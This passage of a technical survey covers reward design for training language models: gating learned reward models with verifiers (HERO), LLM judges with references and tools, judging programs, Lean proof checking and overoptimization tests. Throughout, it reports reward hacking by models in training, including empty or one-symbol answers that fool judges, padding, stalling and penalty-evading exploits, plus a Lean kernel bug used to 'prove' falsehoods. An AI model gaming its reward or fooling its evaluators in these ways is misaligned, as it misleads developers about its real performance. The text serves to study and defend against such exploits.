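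Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses the rule to separate the answers and the reward model to rank them within each group. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and the verifier splits them into accepted and rejected. Each answer then gets

rejected: −α + 2αt

accepted: 1 − β + 2βt

Here t is the answer's position within its own group, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest:

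t = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Rejected answers score between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. The lowest possible accepted score is above the highest possible rejected one only if 1 − β > α, or α + β < 1. Tao and colleagues' definition allows α and β to be as large as 1, but they set both to 0.05 or 0.1 in their main experiments.

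Suppose a group has four answers, with reward-model scores of 6, 2, 9 and 1.

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Plain sum | HERO, α = β = 0.1 | HERO, α = β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | 6 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| B | accepts | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C | rejects | 9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | rejects | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The plain sum ranks C first. With α = β = 0.1, C ranks below both accepted answers. With α = β = 0.6, the groups overlap and C ranks above B.

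C may be a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, or a right one in a format that the verifier doesn't recognise. HERO's gate keeps its score below those of A and B in both cases. If C is right, its score is too low, and the reward model can reduce that error only by scoring C above D.

HERO also adds a correction, of at most α or β, to the verifier's score of 0 or 1. In Cao and colleagues' design, the residual can change a comparison by almost 2, while the prior's differences are mostly below 1. In HERO, with α = β = 0.05, the correction can change a comparison between an accepted and a rejected answer by at most 0.1, while the verifier separates them by 1. The learned part cannot reverse a fixed score's ranking if the differences in that score are larger than any change the learned part can make.

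Within each group, the reward model alone determines the ranking, and the formula can magnify its noise. If the two accepted answers score 5.00 and 5.01, the formula still places them at the bottom and top of the accepted range. This does little harm when β is small, but a trivial difference in score still counts as much as a large one.

### Training results, and why a weighted sum did worse

Tao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter language model on 2,000 problems that the rule could check. They measured its accuracy on two kinds of test, using GPT-4o to grade the hard-to-check answers against reference answers.

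| Training reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

HERO also did best when training used hard-to-check problems, but its lead over the better of the other two methods shrank to 2.3 points on the hard-to-check tests. With a weaker starting model, HERO had the highest average score but scored below both other methods on one of the two hard-to-check test sets.

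Besides the gate, these methods also differ in weighting, as HERO gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, accuracy on one hard-to-check set was 69.4% instead of 73.2%, still well above the 61.0% for the verifier alone. The learned model therefore also affects training through the weighting, which the gate doesn't constrain.

A plain weighted average of the verifier and the reward model did much worse. On the same hard-to-check set, it reached 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4% with verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, about the same as the verifier alone.

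With a weighted average, an answer the verifier rejects can still score higher than one it accepts. If the verifier's weight is w, this happens when the rejected answer's reward-model score is higher by more than w/(1 − w). For weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the required lead is 0.11, 1 and 9. If the average uses raw scores, the first two leads are easy to reach, since thresholds from 1 to 7 fall well inside the reward model's range. Such reversals probably don't fully explain the results, because they should be rarest at a weight of 0.9, yet that weight gave the worst result of the three on the easy-to-check tests.

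Differences in scale also cause trouble. Tao and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The standard version subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), on image generation, notes that the component that varies most then dominates the total, which makes the weights very hard to tune. In circuit design, *SLIC* (2026) notes that the gap between valid and invalid designs can obscure differences in quality among the valid ones.

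Both adjust each component to a common scale before combining them. In the image experiments, this raised the preference score and faithfulness to the prompt. But once the two components are of similar size, a high enough preference score can again compensate for a failed check, so the scaling doesn't restore a gate.

### When the verifier rejects every answer

On hard problems, the verifier often rejects every answer in a group. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and writes eight answers, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. A reward from the verifier alone then gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because every answer has the same score.

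HERO still ranks the answers that the verifier rejects, and this ranking seems to produce much of its benefit. When Tao and colleagues ranked only the rejected answers and gave every accepted answer the same score, accuracy was 61.4% on easy-to-check tests, 3.1 points above the verifier alone, and 68.4% on the hard-to-check set, 7.4 points above it. The full HERO method gained 3.7 and 12.2 points, respectively.

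The gate gives the least protection on problems where the verifier rejects every answer, because the reward model then determines the entire update, however small α is. Suppose the verifier rejects all four answers to a problem, and their reward-model scores are 9, 6, 2 and 1. With α = 0.1, HERO gives them 0.1, 0.025, −0.075 and −0.1. After standard GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, they become about 1.4, 0.5, −0.8 and −1.1. With α = 0.01 the result is the same, because the division removes the scale.

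Such problems are common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a seven-billion-parameter model got no correct answer on 41.7% of problems in one standard set and 79.2% in a harder one. After a pass of training, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

The method uses a learned model only when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. In that case, a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, supplies the signal. If the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others, it alone determines the update. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one.

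Agrawal and colleagues also proved that a model gains nothing from a trick that raises or rescales every score in a group by the same amount, because training compares answers only with each other. The proof doesn't rule out tricks that favour one answer over another. Padding an answer with extra steps could still work, because the credit for a step is the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the answer. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a wrong ten-step answer gets 5, and the first step of a wrong five-step answer gets 2.5.

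A designer can also leave out the learned part when every answer fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes bonuses for good behaviour that count only if the answer is correct. Its correctness score gives partial credit, so many attempts pass at least partly. If almost none did, this rule would block almost every bonus and the model would learn almost nothing. To avoid this, the paper suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or beginning with easier tasks.

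### Evidence on exploitation

Tracking the learned score alongside an independent measure can help show whether a fixed part has reduced exploitation. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, since a reward can also improve a model by giving it more to learn from.

Tao and colleagues trained a model with the reward model as the only source of reward. When they used hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps. Accuracy on a separate test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and almost to zero by step 150. When they trained on problems that the rule could check, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. The choice of training problems can evidently matter as much as the design of the reward.

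This is strong evidence that an unrestricted reward model is exploitable, but not direct evidence that HERO prevents exploitation, because Tao and colleagues give no matching curves for HERO. Their main results list 79.6% on the same test for the reward model trained on hard-to-check problems, so the accuracy comparisons are presumably between models that hadn't yet collapsed. Tao and colleagues also list exploitation of the reward model's remaining biases as a limitation of HERO.

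*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows that a model can exploit a learned score even when its reward also includes a trusted one. A language model edited videos with software tools, and its reward combined a trusted score for the quality of the result with a learned score for each step. After update 30, the learned score kept rising while the quality of results fell. By the end, 44.1% of attempts ran out of room before delivering a video, compared with 0.3% when the reward counted only the result. The model had learned to keep gathering evidence without finishing. Reducing the learned score's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept its early benefit and avoided most of the damage.

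Some direct evidence supports gates. In *What Broke & Why*, a model collected behavioural bonuses while its answers got worse, until the bonuses were made to depend on correctness. *H²R* (2026) compared gates for mathematical reasoning. A hard gate, which gives wrong answers no credit for their reasoning, led to 45.65% accuracy, compared with 41.30% for a softer gate and 39.13% for a plain sum. All three figures are multiples of 1/46, so if the test had 46 problems, the hard gate led by two or three problems, too few to settle the question. The comparison also again measured accuracy, not exploitation.

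### Penalties for known exploits

Designers sometimes subtract a penalty for each exploit they have seen. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for medical exam questions. Their models were supposed to reason first and then answer, but they sometimes stated the answer without reasoning or put the reasoning in the wrong place. The reward was

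1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × format penalty

The early-answer penalty measures how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The format penalty applies when too many words come before the marked reasoning section.

On questions similar to those in training, the share of a Qwen model's answers with either fault fell from 23% to 5%. On less similar questions, it fell from 45% to 20%. For a Llama model, the share fell from 11% to 6% on the similar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on the less similar ones, where accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. Each test had only 200 questions.

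The same detectors set the penalties and measured the faults, so a lower rate shows only that the models triggered the detectors less often. The models may have reasoned more or merely phrased their shortcuts differently. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that training with a penalty on detectable exploits produced models that used undetectable ones at a high rate, which gives reason to suspect the second explanation.

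Testing each part of a combined reward separately isn't enough, because the answer that maximises the combination can be poor even if each part measures something worthwhile. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore defines exploitation as a property of the combined reward. For example, it is reasonable to score both correctness and brevity, but if brevity has too much weight, the highest-scoring strategy is to write almost nothing. A gate that counts brevity only when the answer is correct prevents this particular trade-off.

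The designer should be able to trust the gate itself. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a learned detector reduces the reward of suspicious answers. Known exploits kept 5–7% of their reward and genuine answers kept 78–82%, but the detector can have blind spots. Fixed verifiers can have them too. One verifier in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) checks only the last part of each answer, so it accepts answers whose mistakes come earlier. HERO would rank these flawed answers above every rejected answer.

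## Judges that rely on checkers, references and tools

HERO's rule works only for problems with a known answer. Much of what language models write has some parts that a program can check exactly and others that it can't. A program can check whether code passes its tests, for example, but not whether another programmer will find it easy to read. A developer can therefore use exact procedures for the parts that can be checked this way and a judge for the rest.

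The order in which the developer combines the results can change the grade. Suppose three programs compete for the top grade. Each goes through 20 tests and a static check that looks for unsafe commands without running the code. A judge also rates each program's readability from 0 to 1.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Static check | passes | passes | fails |
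| Readability | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Product of the three scores | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Product, if any failed test counts as 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Only A passes every check, but B has the higher average and the higher plain product, because it loses 0.1 for its failed tests and gains 0.5 for readability. If the developer turns the test score into a pass or fail and then multiplies, A wins. If the developer multiplies first and then applies a pass mark of 0.5, B passes and A fails. The order also matters when the judge picks a shortlist to save computing time. If it keeps the two most readable programs, it drops A before running any tests, and both remaining programs then fail.

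The developer could instead show the judge all the test reports and ask for one grade. The judge might detect that a test is wrong, which a fixed formula can't do, but it might also give B full marks. In any such design, it matters which component makes the final decision and whether that component can misread or ignore a trusted result.

| Support for the judge | Final decision | How a trusted result can be lost |
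|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | The judge | The judge misreads or ignores it |
| A checker that runs first | The checker for some cases, the judge for the rest | The judge errs on the cases that reach it |
| Tools that the judge calls | The judge | The judge skips the tool, writes the wrong check or misreads the output |
| A judging program written in advance | The program | Nothing can ignore the program, but its rules may be wrong |

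### Judges with only a reference answer

A judge that is given the correct answer as a reference may still not use it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the reference answer and a response, and had to say whether the response was correct. The model being trained began to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them as correct.

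Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, on five sets of questions, so every acceptance was an error. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step."

| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
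| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Each judge's worst case is the combination of response and question set that fooled it most often. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it was a blank space in reply to high-school mathematics problems.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time on a public benchmark for such judges, and its verdicts on real answers closely matched human verdicts. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 to 14 billion, which were accurate and made few false acceptances.

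Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked better in mathematics. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference answer, its false acceptances on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. They fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, a kind of task for which judges often need the question.

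Extra training helped most. Zhao and colleagues added the first sentences of 20,000 model answers to a judge's training data, all labelled as wrong because such openings usually contain no real work. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, although none of the ten appeared in the added data. This is encouraging, but the ten responses resemble the added examples, and a model in training can search for quite different responses that fool the judge.

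These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better on empty responses, but they still make other kinds of errors. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answer a search query. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", it gave a 2 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the human assessor gave the passage a 0.

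### Running a rule before the judge

A developer can avoid some of these errors by letting rules decide first, as HERO does with answer-matching rules in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that when such rules accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest set. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. The rules rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms.

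Huang, Zeng and colleagues therefore accepted whatever the rule accepted and had a small language model recheck the rest. A model trained with this combination reached 57.3% on a group of mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rule alone.

They then trained the small model to verify answers. On the cases that the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the trained verifier worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward climbed steeply while GPT-4o's grades for the same model's answers did not, and those grades later collapsed. The model being trained with this reward had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best test score was only 55.6%.

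The rule couldn't prevent this because its decision was final only for answers it accepted. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and the rule accepts 43 of those and nothing else. The learned verifier then evaluates the other 7 right answers and all 50 wrong ones. A lone brace is always among the answers the rule rejects, so the learned verifier alone determines whether it earns a reward. HERO instead scores every answer the rule rejects below those it accepts, which underrates correct answers in unusual formats.

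A rule that reliably rejects bad answers could close part of the gap. For example, the developer could require a complete mathematical expression before passing an answer to the learned verifier. This would block an answer consisting of a single brace, but probably not every kind of gibberish.

How easily a learned verifier is fooled also depends on its type. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding were often easy to fool. A false claim that the answer was correct fooled their trained verifier 35% of the time, up from 21.7% before its training. A verifier called xVerify, which outputs only a verdict, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake. When they used its three-billion-parameter version in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout.

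The untrained small model also accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, yet no model exploited this weakness during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the models in training were too weak to find it. If so, a verifier that was not exploited in one training run may still be exploited by a stronger model.

The two studies report very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted empty symbols 0.4% of the time in tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, but accepted most blank and punctuation-only responses in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The questions and prompts differed, and just hiding the question greatly changed Zhao and colleagues' results. A judge's published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with another prompt.

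Rules alone are still not sufficient. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared models trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and found that a strong model-based verifier becomes much more important as answers get harder to check. A rule that rejects most correct answers gives a model little to learn from, even if the answers it accepts are reliably correct.

### Splitting the requirements between code and a judge

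Many instructions combine requirements that code can check with others that need judgement, such as "use at most 100 words and sound friendly". The checker and the judge can then handle separate requirements, so neither has to correct the other. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge style and content. They tested this combination on pairs of answers in which the worse one broke at least one requirement.

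| Method | Worse answer breaks a code-checkable requirement | Worse answer breaks one that needs judgement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and judge | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Some figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because ties count as errors. The judge was especially poor at checking length and keywords, which require counting.

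For training, the code gives an answer 1 if it meets all the requirements the code can check and 0 otherwise. The judge scores the remaining requirements the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores, so an error by the judge can change the reward by at most 0.5. But averaging gives a friendly answer of 300 words that breaks the length limit 0.5, the same as an unfriendly answer of 90 words that meets it. VerIF also allows the two scores to be multiplied, which would give both answers 0, but a model that rarely meets every requirement would then get little guidance.

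Rewarding one model with the average of the code's and the judge's scores raised its result on a standard test of instruction following from 68.4% to 84.5%. Training with either score alone gave clearly worse results, which shows that the two kinds of check complement each other. The experiment doesn't show how well the judge's half of the reward would withstand exploitation.

A language model also wrote VerIF's checking code, but the scripts were simple enough for Peng and colleagues to check by hand, and they found almost no errors. It is therefore reasonable to treat the code as trusted.

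### Tools that the judge calls itself

Splitting the requirements in advance works only if the developer knows what to check. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which decides what to check itself. It reads the answers, writes a short program if it needs one, reads the output and then gives its verdict.

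In one example, a user wanted a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. An ordinary judge, Qwen3-8B, counted 23 in answer A and 20 in answer B, but preferred B because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge wrote code that counted 58 and 60 and found that B was not all in capitals, so it correctly chose A.

Without training, access to tools did not make Qwen3-8B a better judge. When it compared pairs of answers, its average accuracy was 65.5% without tools and 65.7% with them. When it scored each answer separately, tools lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. TIR-Judge, a model of the same size trained to judge with tools, reached 75.7% on pairs. Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data without tools, and it did worse on reasoning and instruction following but slightly better on chat and safety. The tools therefore account for some of the improvement, but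 only on tasks where there is something to compute.

The training reward encourages working code and correct verdicts, but does not depend on whether the verdict follows from the code's output. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right, its code runs without errors and its format is correct. It earns 0.1 if only the verdict is right, and nothing if the verdict is wrong. A judge that runs an irrelevant program, ignores the output and guesses correctly therefore earns the full reward. Training on many examples should make this a poor strategy, but does not guarantee that the judge will avoid it when an optimiser has found an unusual answer.

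When a computed result should decide the outcome, the developer can let the surrounding program make the decision instead of the judge. In the letter example, the program could reject any answer that is not in capitals, and the judge could choose among the rest.

### Judging programs that a model writes in advance

A developer can go further and remove the judge from grading. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) asked GPT-4o to write 52 programs that score answers on qualities such as structure, relevance and readability. They then used a statistical method to estimate how reliable each program is and combine the programs' votes. Labelling about 60,000 pairs of answers this way cost $0.053, compared with an estimated $184 for using GPT-4o as the judge.

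The programs were less accurate than a language-model judge on most tasks. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala trained separate small reward models on labels from each. With one dataset, the model trained on the programs' labels scored 75.0% on ordinary chat and 59.5% on reasoning, while the model trained on the judge's labels scored 91.9% and 82.3%. On difficult chat examples, the model trained on the programs' labels scored slightly higher, 40.6% to 38.4%.

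The programs resisted some known biases. When an answer contained unsupported references, a Qwen2.5-14B judge preferred it 81.2% of the time and the programs only 2.8%. But the programs chose answers with gender bias more often than the judge did, 15.5% of the time compared with 4.9%. Some programs were also easy to exploit because they gave higher scores for headings and words like "therefore". A fixed rule like this can't drift or misread a result, but an optimiser can satisfy it without improving the answer.

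More specific programs written by a stronger model did better. Agichtein and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each search topic. Each program answers four yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether it is on topic and whether it contains an exact answer. A fixed formula turns those answers into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

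The table compares how well these programs and a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge agree with human assessors. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Collection | Programs | Judge | Programs, with 16 human grades per topic | Judge, with the same grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
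| Web passages, 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Long documents (Robust04) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Covid-19 research | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

The programs matched the judge on short passages but did worse on longer documents with more complicated requirements. Agichtein and colleagues designed the method using the 2019 collection and tested it on the 2021 one before making final changes, but the advantage also appeared in the 2022 results.

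The programs mostly look for words, so they can miss an answer that uses different ones. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explained how heat crosses the uninsulated parts of a wall as if over a bridge. The assessor and the judge both gave the passage a 2, but every program looked for a phrase such as "thermal bridge" and gave it a 0.

These results are also relevant to rubrics, the written criteria that many developers give to judges. Agichtein and colleagues tried a single rubric, with one set of checking functions, for all topics. It did worse than a simple word-based classifier, which was 0.20 to 0.47 below the topic-specific programs. A criterion such as "contains an exact answer" is useful only once someone has worked out what would count as an answer to the particular question. For example, one program for "when was the salvation army founded" looked for the years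 1865 and 1878 near words about founding.

Anyone who can read such a program can write a passage to satisfy it, a risk that Agichtein and colleagues mention but did not test. The typical program is about 70 lines long, so a person could review it, but reviewing three programs for every topic would take much of the time the method saves. An unreviewed program applies fixed rules, but those rules are still a language model's guesses about what to look for.

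### Proof checking

Formal proof comes closest to letting a checker settle everything. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a precise statement and then a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes this as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The result does not depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it looks.

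Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A mistake that makes a theorem's formal statement false is fairly harmless, because Lean would reject any proof of it, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code for Fermat's Last Theorem required a, b and c to be positive but covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own argument for fourth powers, and someone who read only "checked in Lean" might think the proof covered the whole theorem.

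Real releases show a similar gap between the code and the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the full result. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with Lean code. According to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the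 papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

Checking a statement can be hard. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, the sporadic groups. The best evidence for the statement's correctness is that a proof of it exists. If a definition were wrong, the list of groups would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This argument is reasonable for a complete classification, but it doesn't help when an error would make a theorem weaker and therefore easier to prove.

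A reader also has to check what the kernel accepted, because Lean lets authors add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip part of a proof with the command "sorry". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains how to list the axioms a proof depends on. The list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

The kernel itself can have errors, although they are rare. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help, and it exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of anything. The developers say they published a fix within an hour of receiving a report of the bug (quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to Lean (2026), an independent checker did not have this bug but had a different one, which Kumar could use to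 get past it too. A second checker therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

When a proof checker supplies the reward for training or search, the developer should fix the formal statement before the search begins. A system that writes both the statement and the proof can earn the reward by choosing an easier statement. If a language model judges whether the statement matches the original question, the system can exploit that model's errors. A person can check the meaning of a fixed statement once, and the proof checker's kernel can then grade any number of attempted proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives mathematicians instructions for using AI to verify their own papers. They are well placed to choose the formal statement, since the person who wrote a theorem is usually best able to recognise a version that is too weak.

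## Testing the combined evaluator, and finding where the trusted part is wrong

Most trusted parts are harder to check than the formal statement of a theorem, because a formula, rule or test suite may fail only on unusual inputs. Developers therefore need to test the finished evaluator. They can do this in five steps.

1. Compare the trusted part alone, a wholly learned evaluator and the combination.
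2. Repeat the comparison on whole regions of inputs that were missing from the training data.
3. Raise the optimisation pressure step by step, and plot the evaluator's score against an independent measure of quality.
4. Search for inputs where the residual is large.
5. Audit a sample of the highest-scoring candidates. An audit establishes a candidate's true value by measurement, a slower calculation or a careful human check.

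### Comparing three evaluators on held-out regions

The wholly learned evaluator should be a black box trained on the same data as the combination and tuned as much. The residual alone can't serve as this baseline because it predicts the trusted part's error, not the score. Comparing the combination with the trusted part alone shows whether the residual adds anything, and comparing it with the black box shows whether the trusted part does. On the Tamar Bridge, the best model depended on how much of the temperature range the data covered, so the comparison needs training sets of several sizes.

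Testing on randomly chosen points misses extrapolation error. Suppose an engineer has a reading for every 0.1°C between 0 and 30°C and sets aside a random tenth of them for testing. About 99% of the test readings have a training reading 0.1°C away. If the engineer instead sets aside the readings above 25°C, the test readings are up to 5°C from the nearest training reading.

The best regions to hold out are those the optimiser will probably enter, such as faster flights, heavier loads or closer atoms. For a reward model, a region could be a whole type of task, or all the answers from a stronger language model. The engineer has to refit everything, including θ and the limit b, without data from the held-out region. Otherwise the evaluator will have been fitted using information about the region it is tested on.

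### Raising the optimisation pressure

The plot in the third step became standard after Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models fail when optimised against. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. When they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

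For best-of-n sampling, the number of draws sets the pressure, and the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

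The gain under reinforcement learning followed d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing optimisers, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so that plot is better for a developer who may change optimisers later. It also helps diagnose the evaluator's errors. Independent normal errors would only slow the rise in the gold score, so a fall suggests that the errors are heavy-tailed or are worse for some kinds of candidate than for others.

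More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model with normally distributed rewards. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K passes about log M, extra optimisation no longer helps, and only more data can. The test of the claim about data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies.

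If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Adding preference data is therefore an inefficient way to make a reward model withstand a strong search. This makes a correct trusted part more attractive, though Aouad and colleagues did not test one. They also used a gold model instead of people, and selected among existing answers without training a new policy.

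Their set-up is easy to copy for language models. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, then used subsets of this pool to estimate the average winner for every smaller number of draws. The independent measure must not share the evaluator's errors, so it shouldn't use the same formula or labels, or a judge built on the same model.

A plot without a peak is evidence of safety only up to the highest pressure tested. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality, instead of peaking, can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

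### An invented example

In this invented example, a design tool proposes brackets at random, and an evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. The trusted part is a strength formula that leaves out buckling, so it overrates very thin brackets. The training data contain no thin brackets, and the learned residual is zero for them.

| Bracket | Share of proposals | True value | Trusted part | Residual | Total score |
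|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 7 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| Very thin | 0.1% | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The evaluator's average error on random proposals is only 0.006, and a random test of 500 proposals has a 61% chance of including no thin brackets.

| Proposals searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
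| 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The score rises throughout the search, but the true value peaks at about 36 proposals and is back to its starting level by 450. For the same peak, the formula from Gao and colleagues would put the return to the starting level at about 93,000 proposals, so extrapolating their smooth curve to an evaluator with one rare, large error would be unwise.

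The comparison in the first step shows that the fault is in the trusted part, not the residual, because the trusted part alone also ranks thin brackets first. If a black box trained on the same data happens to score thin brackets at 4, the proposal it ranks highest out of 1,000 has a true value of 7. This doesn't make the black box a better evaluator in general, because it has no data on thin brackets either and could as easily have scored them at 9.

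### Searching for large residuals

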